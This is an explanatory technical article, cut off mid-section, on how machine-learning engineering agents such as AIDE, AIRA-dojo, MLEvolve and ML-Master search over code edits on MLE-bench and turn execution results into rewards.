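# Tree Search over Code Edits in Machine-Learning Engineering Agents, and How Execution Feedback Prunes Branches

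## The task and the parts of a search over programs

A machine-learning engineering agent is software that uses a large language model to build other machine-learning systems. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, such as predicting house prices. The agent writes a program that trains a predictive model, runs it, reads the result and writes another version. Many of these agents keep every version and choose at each step which one to change next, so the versions form a tree. Each node of the tree, called a candidate, is a complete program stored with the result of running it. Each edge, called an edit, is the change that turns a parent candidate into a child. The language model that writes the code is called the backbone. The harness is the outer program that calls the backbone, runs the code and keeps the tree.

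This trial and error is necessary because nobody can tell how good a machine-learning program is by reading it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that a machine-learning solution lacks the pass-or-fail tests that ordinary software has. Its quality is a number measured on unseen data, and even estimating that number can take hours of computing.

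### What the agent receives and what it returns

Most of the research uses tasks from Kaggle, a website where organisers post a dataset and people compete to make the best predictions from it. The agent receives a written description of the task, labelled data (cases with their correct answers), a metric for scoring predictions, and a limit on time and hardware. It must return a file of predictions for further cases whose answers it cannot see.

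In the Kaggle competition *Jigsaw – Agile Community Rules Classification*, entrants build a model that predicts whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The training file has 2,029 rows. Each row contains a comment, its forum, one rule (such as no advertising), two sample comments that break the rule, two that follow it, and a label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise). The test file omits the labels and includes rules that don't appear in the training file. The metric is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher probability than a randomly chosen comment that follows the rule. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The organisers compute the AUC for each rule and average the results.

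Jin and colleagues show a simplified solution, about two dozen lines of Python, that an agent wrote for this task. The program uses a ready-made language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how close the comment is to the rule and to the four samples. It passes these measurements and the number of web links in the comment to logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Before making predictions, it tests this approach by setting aside every comment about one rule, training on the rest, and measuring the AUC on the comments it set aside. It repeats this for each rule and prints the average, then retrains on all the rows and writes the submission file.

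### Training, validation and test data

That printed average is a validation score, and the whole search depends on it. A model learns from training data, but it can do very well on those rows by memorising the answers, so its training score is a poor guide to how it will do on new cases. To estimate that, the program holds back some labelled rows from training, called validation data. Test data are used only for the final grade, and the agent never sees their labels.

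A validation score is reliable only if the validation data differ from the training data in the same way the test data do. The moderation program holds out whole rules because the test file contains unseen rules; a random split would put comments about the same rule on both sides and inflate the score. In another Kaggle task, on bicycle rentals, the training data cover the first 19 days of each month and the test data cover the remaining days, so the validation split should also be by date. When data are scarce, programs often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the labelled rows into five parts, train five times with a different part held out each time, and average the five scores.

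Data is often scarce. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the sizes of ten competitions. One has 800,000 training rows and 100,000 test rows, while another, on cleaning up scanned documents, has 115 training images and 29 test images. Holding back a fifth of those 115 for validation leaves 23 images to guide the search.

The search can't use the test score to choose between programs because the agent doesn't have the test labels. They are withheld because a score used to pick winners stops being a fair estimate of performance on new data, since some candidates win by luck or by fitting the quirks of those particular rows. Human competitors have the same problem. Kaggle often lets them make up to five submissions a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, and *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) found that submissions sometimes overfit to it. The search therefore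 uses validation scores, and the test score is kept for the final judgement. The difference between the two, the validation-test gap, causes much of the difficulty in later sections.

### MLE-bench

The standard set of tasks is MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues built at OpenAI. They started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted community contests, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. Each task contains the competition's description, its data, code that grades a submission, and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a contest ends, so in most cases the team held out part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set.

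The 75 competitions fall into three tiers, based on the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training. The 22 low-complexity tasks would take under two hours, the 38 medium-complexity tasks two to ten hours, and the 15 high-complexity tasks more than ten. In the original experiments, an agent had 24 hours per competition on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), and most later work keeps the same time limit. The rules forbid the agent from looking up other people's solutions or writing predictions by hand. The agent may check that its submission file has a valid format any number of times, but the checking tool doesn't return a score.

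The grade is a medal. The team compares the agent's test score with Kaggle's private leaderboard, the one behind the final standings, and applies Kaggle's own thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Number of teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | best 10% | best 20% | best 40% |
| 100 to 249 | first 10 places | best 20% | best 40% |
| 250 to 999 | first 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams | first 50 places | first 100 places |
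| 1,000 or more | first 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams | best 5% | best 10% |

The main measure is the medal rate, the share of runs that earn at least a bronze medal. It is demanding but coarse, since a run that misses bronze by one place counts the same as a run that crashes. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) prefer the percentile rank, *P* = 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of entries and *R* is the agent's place among them. An agent that came 262nd of 3,243 in the bicycle competition would have a percentile rank of about 92 and a bronze medal, while one that came 1,357th of 4,978 in a house-price competition would have a percentile rank of about 73 and no medal.

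One pass over all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many researchers run a subset. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity tasks, so medal rates on it run well above those on the full benchmark, and the two are not directly comparable. Its data take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set, according to OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository. OpenAI describes a later subset, MLE-bench-30, in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as 30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions among those under 50 gigabytes and under 10 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose it over Lite because it covers a wider range of difficulty, with 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-complexity tasks.

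The benchmark has flaws that affect how to interpret its results. Its human comparison is approximate, because the test sets are mostly new and the agents have tools that the original competitors lacked. The backbone's training data may also have included winning solutions. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting every description to hide which competition it came from. One agent's medal rate hardly changed (8.4% against 8.5%), but that result covers a single 2024 model. OpenAI lists several tasks that leak their answers, including a Lite task on requests for free pizza in which one data field reveals the outcome. On three other Lite tasks, the top and median scores on the human leaderboard are so close that a tiny change in score can decide a medal.

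### The search in formal terms

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, state the problem as one of optimisation. Let *S* be the set of all possible programs and let *h*(*s*) be the score of program *s*. The goal is to find

*s*\* = argmax *h*(*s*), over all *s* in *S*,

that is, the program with the highest score. (Where a lower number is better, as with an error, flip the sign.) They call *h* stateless: the score depends on the program alone and not on the path that led to it. This assumption makes tree search possible, because the harness can compare any two candidates directly and can return to an old one at any time.

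The assumption holds only roughly in practice. Training involves chance, so the same program can score differently on two runs. In many agents, each program also makes its own validation split and reports its own score, so two candidates may be tested in slightly different ways.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, give a more general account, which covers nearly every system in this field. The agent grows a directed graph whose nodes are candidates and whose edges are edits. It is a graph rather than a tree because some edits combine two parents. Five parts specify the search:

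- The fitness function gives each candidate a value, nominally between 0 and 1. It is usually a stand-in for the true quality, which the agent cannot observe; a validation score is the normal choice.
- The selection policy, or search policy, chooses which existing candidate or candidates to work on next.
- The operators are the kinds of edit available. Each takes one or more candidates and produces a new one.
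- The operator policy decides which operator to apply to the chosen candidate.
- The stopping rule ends the search when the time or the permitted number of candidates runs out, when progress stalls, or when a score is good enough.

Separating the five parts lets a researcher change one and hold the other four fixed. Two agents usually differ in their prompts, search policy and computing environment all at once, so a researcher cannot tell from their medal rates which difference mattered.

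### AIDE, the simplest complete case

AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) is the agent that Jiang and colleagues built at the company Weco AI and first released in 2024. Most later systems extend it or compare themselves with it. Its main loop is short enough to give in full:

1. Start with an empty tree and an empty program as the base.
2. Send the backbone the base program and a short summary of earlier attempts, and receive a new program.
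3. Run the new program and obtain its score.
4. Add the program and its score to the tree, with an edge from the base.
5. Apply the search policy to the tree to choose the next base, and go back to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, return the program with the best score.

Steps 2 and 5 contain what little sophistication the method has. AIDE has three main operators: draft writes a program from scratch, debug repairs a broken one, and improve makes a single change to a working one. A fixed rule picks among them. If the tree holds fewer than the required number of drafts, AIDE writes another. Otherwise, it debugs a broken candidate at the tip of a branch that has not reached its limit on successive repairs. If no candidate qualifies, AIDE improves the one with the best validation score.

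The search's behaviour depends a good deal on its settings. The public version, Weco's *AIDE ML*, makes five drafts and runs for 20 steps by default. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues allowed up to 500 candidates and set the debugging depth limit to 20 and the debugging probability to 1, so repairs always came before improvements.

In an invented run on the moderation task, AIDE writes five drafts. Three work, with validation scores of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.64, and two crash. Step 6 repairs one of the broken drafts, which then scores 0.68. Steps 7 and 8 go to the other, which crashes once more and then scores 0.63. From step 9 on, AIDE works from the 0.68 candidate. If switching to a different text model raises the score to 0.70, the next edit starts from that version. If that edit scores only 0.69, the following one starts from the 0.70 version again. The drafts at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.66 stay in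 the tree, but AIDE never edits them again, because a greedy search policy always edits the best candidate so far.

### Fixed menus and long transcripts

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is much older than language models. Conventional AutoML systems search a space that experts define in advance, consisting of a list of model types and a grid of settings for each. H2O, for example, tries six families of algorithm, including random forests, linear models and neural networks, samples settings at random from its grid and blends the best models. An agent that edits code can go beyond a predefined space and try anything Python can express, such as comparing a Reddit comment with the sample violations beside it. The backbone's general knowledge steers it towards edits that have some chance of working. However, a candidate may fail to run at all, which is why AIDE needs a debug operator.

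On 16 Kaggle tasks with tabular data, Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE beat 51% of human competitors on average and H2O beat 35%. H2O had only ten minutes per task, though, so we can't infer much from the margin about what AutoML could do with a day.

AIDE also differs from language-model agents that work in one continuous session. These typically follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats, while the harness appends everything to one transcript. The history of the whole session serves as the state of the problem. This is flexible, but the transcript eventually reaches the limit of what the model can take in, and old failures remain in it alongside the current code. AIDE's backbone model instead receives one program and a summary at a time, and the rest is stored in the tree, outside the model. This keeps the input short, but a single call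 cannot investigate a problem over several steps.

### The first results

In 2024, Chan and colleagues compared AIDE with two agents of the continuous kind on the full benchmark. When all three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, AIDE had a medal rate of 8.7%, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, a general coding agent, and 0.8% for MLAB, an agent from an earlier research benchmark. With o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, AIDE's overall rate rose to 16.9%, but it was much higher on low-complexity tasks (34.3%) than on medium-complexity (8.8%) or high-complexity ones (10.0%).

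These figures are often cited as evidence for tree search, but they are weaker evidence than they look. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE's harness kept prompting the backbone model for improvements until it ran out of time or reached 500 candidates. Some of AIDE's advantage, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from repeated prompting rather than from tree search. The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' comparison on the Lite tasks, where o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of runs on its own and 36.4% with AIDE, because removing AIDE removes both the repeated prompting and the search.

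In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o with AIDE gained more from repeated attempts than from longer runs. With six independent attempts at each competition, it won a medal in 17.0% of them, about the same as o1-preview with one attempt. Extending a single run from 24 to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's rate from 8.7% to 11.8%, but the number of medals sometimes fell along the way because AIDE replaced its chosen program with one that did worse on the test data. Medal rates on MLE-bench have since risen several-fold, and Jin and colleagues put the best system's rate at over 60% by early 2026.

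## How the agent proposes an edit

For each edit, the harness fills in a prompt template for the chosen operator and sends it to the backbone, which returns a short plan and some code. Since AIDE and the agents closest to it keep no running transcript, the prompt has to contain all the relevant information about the task, the current program and earlier failed attempts.

### The operators

Most later agents keep AIDE's three operators in some form. Toledo and colleagues rewrote the prompts and added a fourth operator, crossover, for AIRA-dojo, the framework they built at Meta to compare agents under equal conditions.

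| Operator | What the backbone receives | What it returns | When the harness calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Task description, overview of the data, ideas from other drafts | A plan and a complete program | At the start, until there are enough drafts |
| Debug | A broken program, its error output, earlier attempts to repair it | A repair plan and a complete program | After a crash, up to a limit |
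| Improve | A working program, its printed output, improvements already tried on it | One idea and a program that carries it out | When the search policy picks a working candidate |
| Crossover | Two existing programs | One program that combines parts of both | In evolutionary search, in place of some improvements |

AIRA-dojo's draft prompt states the hardware, the installed packages and the time limit for a run. It requires exactly one idea and one self-contained script, which must print a five-fold cross-validation score and save the test predictions. It also warns against several outdated function calls, presumably because the backbone models kept writing them. The prompt forbids exploratory data analysis, which means inspecting the data before choosing a model, and the model could not act on the findings within a single call anyway. To compensate, AIDE includes a short preview of the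 data in each prompt, such as the number of rows and the column names.

The debug prompt forbids any change to the program's core method. Without that rule, the agent's language model could "repair" a crashing neural network by replacing it with logistic regression. The run would succeed, but its result would provide no evidence about the original idea.

The improve prompt includes the parent program's printed output, so execution feedback affects the search in two ways. The harness turns it into a score, and the backbone receives it as text before proposing the next edit.

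Crossover, which combines two candidate programs, is useful because a weak candidate can contain a good part. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, AIRA2, uses crossover for 15% of its edits. They describe a run on a chemistry task, predicting the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms, in which the agent had a program good enough for a bronze medal. Crossover took an efficient data-preparation method from a much weaker program and added it to this one, and the result reached silver and eventually gold.

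### One change at a time

AIDE's improve operator calls for exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) or an added technique against overfitting. Jiang and colleagues limit it to one change so that the effect on performance can be measured directly. The child differs from its parent only in that change, so the difference between their scores estimates the change's effect.

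With two changes this no longer works. Write *A* and *B* for the effect of each change alone, and *AB* for any extra effect of having both. Then

*h*(child) − *h*(parent) = *A* + *B* + *AB* + noise,

and the harness observes only the total. To separate the terms it would have to run a program with the first change alone and another with the second alone. For *k* changes there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to run, which is 31 when *k* is five, and each may take hours to train.

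Suppose the edit that raised the score in the invented moderation run from 0.68 to 0.70 had made two changes. It used a better text model, which raised the score by 0.03, and removed a useful feature, which lowered it by 0.01. The search would keep both changes, so every later program in the branch would lack the feature. In the record of the attempt, part of the gain would be attributed to removing it. A crash would also be harder to fix, because the debug operator would have to work out which change caused it.

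However, some changes improve the score only in combination. In the chemistry run, AIRA2 trained its model to predict a related quantity as well as the required one, and the validation score fell. The agent then edited this lower-scoring program, whereas a greedy policy would have gone back to the earlier one. The logs showed that training had used 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and that the error was still falling, so the agent trained a larger model for longer, which earned the bronze medal. This is a single case that the developers chose to show their system at its best, but it illustrates the weakness of judging each change by its immediate effect.

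AIRA-dojo loosens the rule. Its improve prompt still calls for one idea, but the idea can be larger if the candidate already has more children. With fewer than two children, the harness requests a minimal, low-risk adjustment. With two or three it requests a moderate upgrade, and with five or more a substantial extension, which may include combining several models, adapting a pretrained one or searching exhaustively over settings. The published rule does not cover four children. The aim is to prevent over-engineering early on while allowing ambitious edits after simple ones have been tried. A substantial extension amounts to several changes, so its score reveals little about which one helped.

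### How much code to rewrite

AIDE and AIRA-dojo have the backbone return the complete program every time, even if the idea is to change one number. This is simple, since the harness only has to run a file. But the backbone must also reproduce the lines that the idea doesn't affect, and it may alter some of them. If it alters the validation split, the child's score is no longer comparable with its parent's. AIRA-dojo's prompt includes an instruction, in capitals, to keep the evaluation consistent.

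Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, argue that rewriting everything at each step is inefficient and hard to control. Their agent splits the work between two calls. A planner decides which module of the program to change and why, and a coder then writes the change in one of three modes:

- In base mode, the coder writes a whole program from scratch. This is mainly for first drafts.
- In stepwise mode, it writes one module at a time to the planner's specification. This is for complicated tasks whose programs have several stages.
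- In diff mode, it returns pairs of text blocks, each with some existing code and its replacement. This is for refining a program that already works.

In one example, from a task on photographs of the retina, a branch had stopped improving after six steps. The planner attributed this to the image model's poor detection of tiny lesions and specified a second network to run beside it. This was a large change to the approach, but the coder made it with a short edit of a few replacement blocks, which left the rest of the code unchanged.

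Du and colleagues tested this part of the agent by replacing it with one-shot generation of the whole program. On the 22 Lite tasks, the medal rate fell from 81.8% to 72.7%, a difference of two competitions, which is small enough to be luck. The test removed both the separate planning call and the patches, so even a real loss could have come from either change.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, restrict each edit to one component of the program and use an experiment to choose the component. They object that agents which revise the whole program at once tend to move on too soon, for example from features to model choice, without trying many options for either. Their agent begins with a program built from models that it finds through a web search. It then repeats the following steps:

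1. The backbone writes an ablation script, which runs variants of the current program with individual components altered or switched off.
2. A further call summarises the results, and another picks the block of code whose alteration changed the score most, with a preference for blocks that the agent has not yet refined.
3. The backbone proposes a plan for that block, rewrites the block alone and puts it back into the program, which the harness runs.
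4. The backbone sees the plans tried so far on this block, with their scores, and proposes another.
5. After four plans, the agent keeps the best resulting program if it beats the current one, and returns to step 1.

In the main experiments this outer loop ran four times, giving 16 trial edits. All four versions of a block start from the same program, so their scores are comparable. The ablations take additional computing time. They are also an imperfect guide to what to edit, because the component that matters most doesn't always have the most room to improve. Switching off a good text model would hurt the moderation program badly even if no better text model were available.

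Nam and colleagues compared their agent, MLE-STAR, with AIDE on the Lite tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash for both and three runs per task. AIDE's medal rate was 25.8%, and MLE-STAR's was 43.9%, or 37.9% without a final stage that combines several solutions. The 12-point gap that remains without that stage cannot all be attributed to component-wise editing, because MLE-STAR also had web search and checks for leaked or unused data. The search probably mattered a good deal, since on image tasks AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a 2015 design, while MLE-STAR mostly chose newer ones. Nam and colleagues also found that the error fell fastest in the first rounds of refinement, and they credit the ablations for finding the most influential blocks first. But almost any search makes its easiest gains early, so this is weak evidence that the ablations were responsible.

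Splitting a program into several files makes local edits even easier, because an edit can replace the data loader without touching the model's file. However, the files must use matching function names and data formats. Parts of a single file must match too, which is why, in the retina example, the MLEvolve planner listed the names and formats that the coder had to preserve. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that a fixed set of prompts handles multi-file programs badly, because nobody can predict the dependencies in advance.

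### What the backbone sees of earlier attempts

A backbone that isn't shown earlier attempts is likely to propose the same popular ideas repeatedly. AIDE therefore includes a summary of the whole tree in every draft and improve prompt. The summary lists what each attempt tried, its score, its settings, and hints from any errors, but leaves out the full code and logs. It grows with the tree and mixes unrelated branches, so when the backbone is working on a neural network for the moderation task, its prompt would also describe every adjustment to a logistic regression elsewhere in the tree.

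Toledo and colleagues' AIRA-dojo limits which earlier candidates appear in the prompt, depending on the operator. For an improvement, the prompt includes only the existing children of the chosen candidate. For a draft, it includes the other drafts. The model is then told to write something different from everything on the list. This should encourage variety without filling the prompt with distant history. The list starts afresh whenever the search moves to a new candidate, so an idea that failed on the parent can be tried again on the child. Retrying it may be wasteful, but the idea may also work in the changed program.

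For debugging, AIRA-dojo shows the backbone the ancestors in the current chain of repairs, to keep it from undoing and redoing the same fix. Suppose a program runs out of memory, and the backbone makes it process fewer rows at a time. The program now runs too slowly and hits the time limit. If the prompt includes only this latest failure, the backbone may well raise the number of rows again and bring back the memory error. With both failures in the prompt, it can look for a change that avoids both.

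Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, also argue against showing everything, because a long, unsorted history overwhelms a reasoning model and makes its output unreliable. Their agent explores several branches in parallel, selects insights and execution feedback from them, and feeds these into the backbone model's reasoning before the next edit. One branch can therefore use what another has found, which AIRA-dojo's sibling lists do not allow. ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of runs on the full benchmark in 12 hours, compared with 22.4% for the best earlier agent, but the two agents differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to ML-Master's memory.

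MLEvolve searches its history instead of showing a fixed part of it. After each successful run, the harness stores the plan, the outcome and an analysis. Before the next edit, the planner writes a rough plan, and the harness uses that text to look up similar attempts, both successes and failures. The planner then revises its plan in the light of them. After a crash, the error message serves as the search text, and the harness looks for similar errors that the agent has already solved. The ranking combines a keyword search with a search by meaning. A record *d* that comes in position *r*₁ in the keyword results and *r*₂ in the other receives

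score(*d*) = *α* / (*k* + *r*₁) + (1 − *α*) / (*k* + *r*₂),

where *α* sets the weight of the keyword search and *k* is a constant that reduces the advantage of the very top positions.

The evidence that memory helps is mixed. Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with and without its summary of the whole tree and found nearly identical medal rates. This suggests that the summary doesn't help AIDE, at least with its greedy policy, but a better-chosen memory might. When Du and colleagues removed MLEvolve's memory, its medal rate on the Lite tasks fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, a difference of three competitions. That memory includes both the record of the run and a hand-prepared list of recommended models for each type of task. In a test on nine tasks, removing either part alone cut the number of medals from six to four. These samples are too small to show which part matters more, or to rule out that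 both drops were chance.

### Better operators under the same search

In the cleanest test of AIRA-dojo's operators, Toledo and colleagues changed only the operators, running the same greedy policy with AIDE's and then with their own. They used DeepSeek-R1 on the 22 Lite tasks, with 20 runs per task. The medal rate was 39.8% with AIDE's operators and 45.5% with AIRA-dojo's. With so many runs, this is firmer evidence than most comparisons in the field.

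It shows that the operators matter, but not which of their features is responsible. The new set differed from AIDE's in the growing complexity of the requested edits, the narrower memory, and an explicit instruction to reason at length before answering. The backbone produced about twice as much text per call as a result, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning. Factors other than the operators and the search policy also matter. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own computing environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with the 35.2% they cite from the original MLE-bench experiments.

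These operators are all single-turn, meaning that the backbone answers once and the harness runs the result. Toledo and colleagues suggested replacing them with complete agents, and AIRA2, from much the same team, does so. Each edit in AIRA2 is a ReAct session. The backbone receives one parent program, or two for crossover, and can inspect the data, run small experiments, read error messages and correct its code before it submits a candidate. Most repairs happen inside the session, so a separate debug operator is unnecessary. One edge of the tree may represent dozens of commands, since only the submitted program becomes a node.

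To measure the benefit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared AIRA2 with a version limited to single-turn operators. Both used Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, with three runs on each of the 30 tasks in MLE-bench-30. The average percentile ranks were:

| Time | Single-turn operators | Multi-step operators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 54.4 | 59.9 | 5.5 |
| 24 hours | 68.6 | 71.8 | 3.2 |
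| 72 hours | 73.7 | 76.0 | 2.3 |

The shrinking difference suggests that single-turn operators are slower rather than incapable. When a program crashes, the single-turn version loses that attempt, but a later call can use the error output that the harness passes to it. Over many edits, the search does what a session does within a single edit. The gap in medal rates also narrows, from 5.6 points at both 3 and 24 hours to 1.1 points at 72 hours (60.0% and 61.1%).

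Each average in the table has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so neither the individual differences nor the exact rate at which they shrink is reliable. Some narrowing is also expected as both versions approach the top of the leaderboard, where each further place is harder to gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that single-turn operators impose a ceiling on performance, but their experiment shows no ceiling within three days. They suspect one would appear in tasks that need more than Python and a command line, such as browsing the web, where each step depends on the result of the last.

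## How running the code becomes a reward

A new candidate is only text until the harness runs it. The run returns printed lines, files and perhaps an error message, but the search policy needs a number, called the reward, to compare candidates.

### From program to score

Suppose the agent in the moderation task has just replaced the text model in its 0.68 program. The harness runs the new version in a container, a sealed environment with its own files and packages and fixed limits on processors, memory and disk space. In AIRA-dojo, the code has near-complete control inside its container and can install whatever it needs, but each session starts from the same original image. Toledo and colleagues adopted containers after early agents damaged their Python installations by adding packages. Starting clean also keeps the comparison between candidates fair, because a program's score doesn't depend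 on files or packages left behind by an earlier one.

The harness also limits how long each program can run. The original MLE-bench experiments allowed nine hours. Toledo and colleagues cut this to four because preliminary tests showed that the shorter limit produced more working candidates in the tree without hurting performance. AIRA2 went back to nine. If a program reaches the limit before printing a score, the search gets no score for it, however good its model might have become.

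When the program stops, AIRA-dojo has its status, printed output and running time. If the program crashed, there is also a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the error. The harness still has to find the validation score among the printed lines, which may include warnings, training errors and a separate score for each fold. Toledo and colleagues use GPT-4o for this, regardless of which model wrote the program. GPT-4o receives the task description, code and output, then fills in a fixed form with whether the run succeeded, a short summary and the validation score.

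The agent in *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), built at Google Cloud, leaves less to interpretation by requiring each program to print a line beginning "Final Validation Metric", followed by the unrounded number. Rounding to two decimals would make 0.85 and 0.8501 look the same. Before the search, a language model reads the task description to identify the metric and whether lower is better, since getting the direction wrong would make the search favour the worst programs. The agent also fixes one validation split in advance so that every candidate is scored on the same rows. After each run, another language-model call extracts the score and judges whether it is valid. It should reject the score if the program computed the wrong metric, used only part of the validation data or trained on that data.

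The coding agent in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) saves its validation score as a single number in a separate file, so the score doesn't have to be extracted from the log. AIRA2's harness computes scores in a second container instead of relying on reported ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that brittle parsing of the output often leaves a score missing or wrong, and even a correctly extracted score can be wrong if the program's evaluation has a bug.

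The harness then stores the result with the program. The system in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) attaches the logs, errors, scores and output files to the node and records whether the submission has a valid format. The agent can later mark a node as invalid, but the node stays in the tree as evidence of what didn't work.

### A simulation that can take hours

Papers on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) call this step simulation, a name that comes from board games. A game-playing program that reaches a new position can finish the game with quick, often random moves and record who wins. One such playout is unreliable, but it takes so little time that the program can average many of them.

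In machine-learning engineering, the simulation is a real training run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one program at a time can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks. If each program has a four-hour limit and uses all of it, the agent can evaluate at most six a day. The search therefore has to get as much information as possible from each run, so the reward's design matters more than it would with thousands of playouts.

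Unlike a playout, which samples a possible future of the position, a validation score measures the candidate as it is now. A rough draft that could be greatly improved gets a low reward because the harness doesn't try out its possible descendants before scoring it.

### Three reward formulas

Write *M*(*v*) for the validation score of candidate *v*, with the sign flipped if a lower number is better. AIRA-dojo rescales each score between the lowest and highest seen so far:

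*R*(*v*) = (*M*(*v*) − *M*min) / (*M*max − *M*min).

An AUC lies between 0 and 1, while an error in predicted house prices may be in the thousands. MCTS adds an exploration bonus to the average reward, and if scores weren't rescaled, that bonus would be huge relative to the reward on one task and negligible on another. Toledo and colleagues rescale the scores, which lets them use the same settings on every task.

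The formula is undefined for a program without a score. Toledo and colleagues give a broken program a fitness of 0 in their description of AIDE, and the example below follows the same convention. AIRA-dojo's tree search also sends a crashed child straight into a repair loop, so the crash often does not decide the edit's final result.

ML-Master, the agent of Liu and colleagues, counts events instead of measuring differences:

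*R*(*v*) = −1 if the candidate has a defect, and otherwise *r*q + *r*d + *r*s.

Each of the three terms is either 0 or 1:

- The quality point, *r*q, is for beating the best score found anywhere in the search.
- The debugging point, *r*d, is for removing a fault that was present in the parent.
- The structural point, *r*s, is for completing an improvement process, which means meeting its stopping condition.

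Liu and colleagues write that improvement stops once no further progress is possible, so a candidate could earn the structural point because its branch has stalled, which is an odd thing to reward.

MLEvolve, from Du and colleagues, has a simpler scale:

- *R*(*v*) = −1 if the run fails or produces no valid score.
- *R*(*v*) = 1 if the run succeeds but doesn't beat the best score in its branch.
- *R*(*v*) = 2 if the run sets a new best score for its branch.

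### Five runs under each formula

In an invented search with a single branch and a metric where higher is better, the first program scores 0.80. An edit to it crashes, and the repaired version scores 0.79. The next edit scores 0.85, and the last one scores 0.8501. No run in this example earns ML-Master's structural point. In the table, the first score counts as a new best, and the rescaled values use the range known after the fifth run.

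| Run | Validation score | AIRA-dojo | ML-Master | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First draft | 0.80 | 0.166 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Edit that crashes | none | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Repaired version | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Next edit | 0.85 | 0.998 | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Last edit | 0.8501 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

ML-Master and MLEvolve give runs 4 and 5 the same reward, although run 4 raised the best score by 0.05 and run 5 raised it by 0.0001, which could easily be luck. ML-Master gives the same single point to run 3, which repaired the program but left it worse than the first draft. When deciding whether to give up on a candidate, ML-Master counts an edit as a successful improvement only if the relative gain is at least 0.001. Run 5's relative gain is about 0.0001, so the edit fails this test even though it is rewarded as a full success.

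With rescaling, the reward rises by 0.83 from the first draft to run 4 and by only 0.002 from run 4 to run 5. But the lowest valid score always becomes 0, which is also the reward for a crash, so the repaired program in run 3 gets no more reward than the broken one.

Rescaled rewards also change as the search goes on. After run 3, the only known scores were 0.80 and 0.79, so the first draft had a reward of 1. By run 5 its reward had fallen to 0.166, although the program had not changed. A single bad candidate can also push the other candidates' rewards close together. If a sixth run scored 0.50, the rewards for 0.79, 0.80 and 0.85 would become 0.83, 0.86 and just under 1, so the 0.05 gain in score from 0.80 to 0.85 would add only 0.14 to the reward. With error metrics that have no upper limit, one very bad run can give all the reasonable candidates almost identical rewards.

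*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) reshapes rewards to separate candidates whose scores lie close together. Its search method, ExTS, improved on specialised tree searches by 5.5% on average in areas such as code generation and prompt writing. The experiments did not cover machine-learning engineering. ExTS also changes when the tree branches, so the gain is only weak evidence for the effect of reward shaping alone.

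The event-based rewards don't have this problem, since a terrible run cannot change the value of a good one, but they do depend on what counts as the best score so far. Suppose another branch had already reached 0.86 before run 4. ML-Master would give runs 4 and 5 nothing, because neither beats the best score in the whole search. MLEvolve would still give each run 2 for improving its own branch. Late in a search, when new records are rare, ML-Master's quality point hardly distinguishes one working program from another. MLEvolve's rule still shows which branches are improving, but it can reward a weak branch for catching up with programs the agent already has.

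In both systems, the reward also depends on when a program is found. In MLEvolve, a program that scores 0.85 earns a reward of 2 if it is found before the program that scores 0.8501, and 1 if it is found after. AIDE's assumption that a program's score is independent of its history doesn't hold for these rewards, though it may hold for the validation score.

Du and colleagues argue that separating failures, working attempts and real improvements makes credit assignment more stable. That is plausible, but their ablations remove parts of the search, memory and coding modes without testing the reward formula by itself. The published medal rates therefore don't show which of the three designs is best.

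### Adding running time to the reward

None of these formulas includes a program's running time. Chen and colleagues object that an agent could improve accuracy by 0.1% while increasing training time from one hour to ten, and an ordinary search would rank the slower program higher. Every later version of it would probably be slow too, leaving time for fewer attempts.

Their agent, MARS, starts with the same rescaled score as AIRA-dojo, here called *G*(*v*), and sets it to 0.5 when all scores so far are equal. It then multiplies this by a factor that depends on time:

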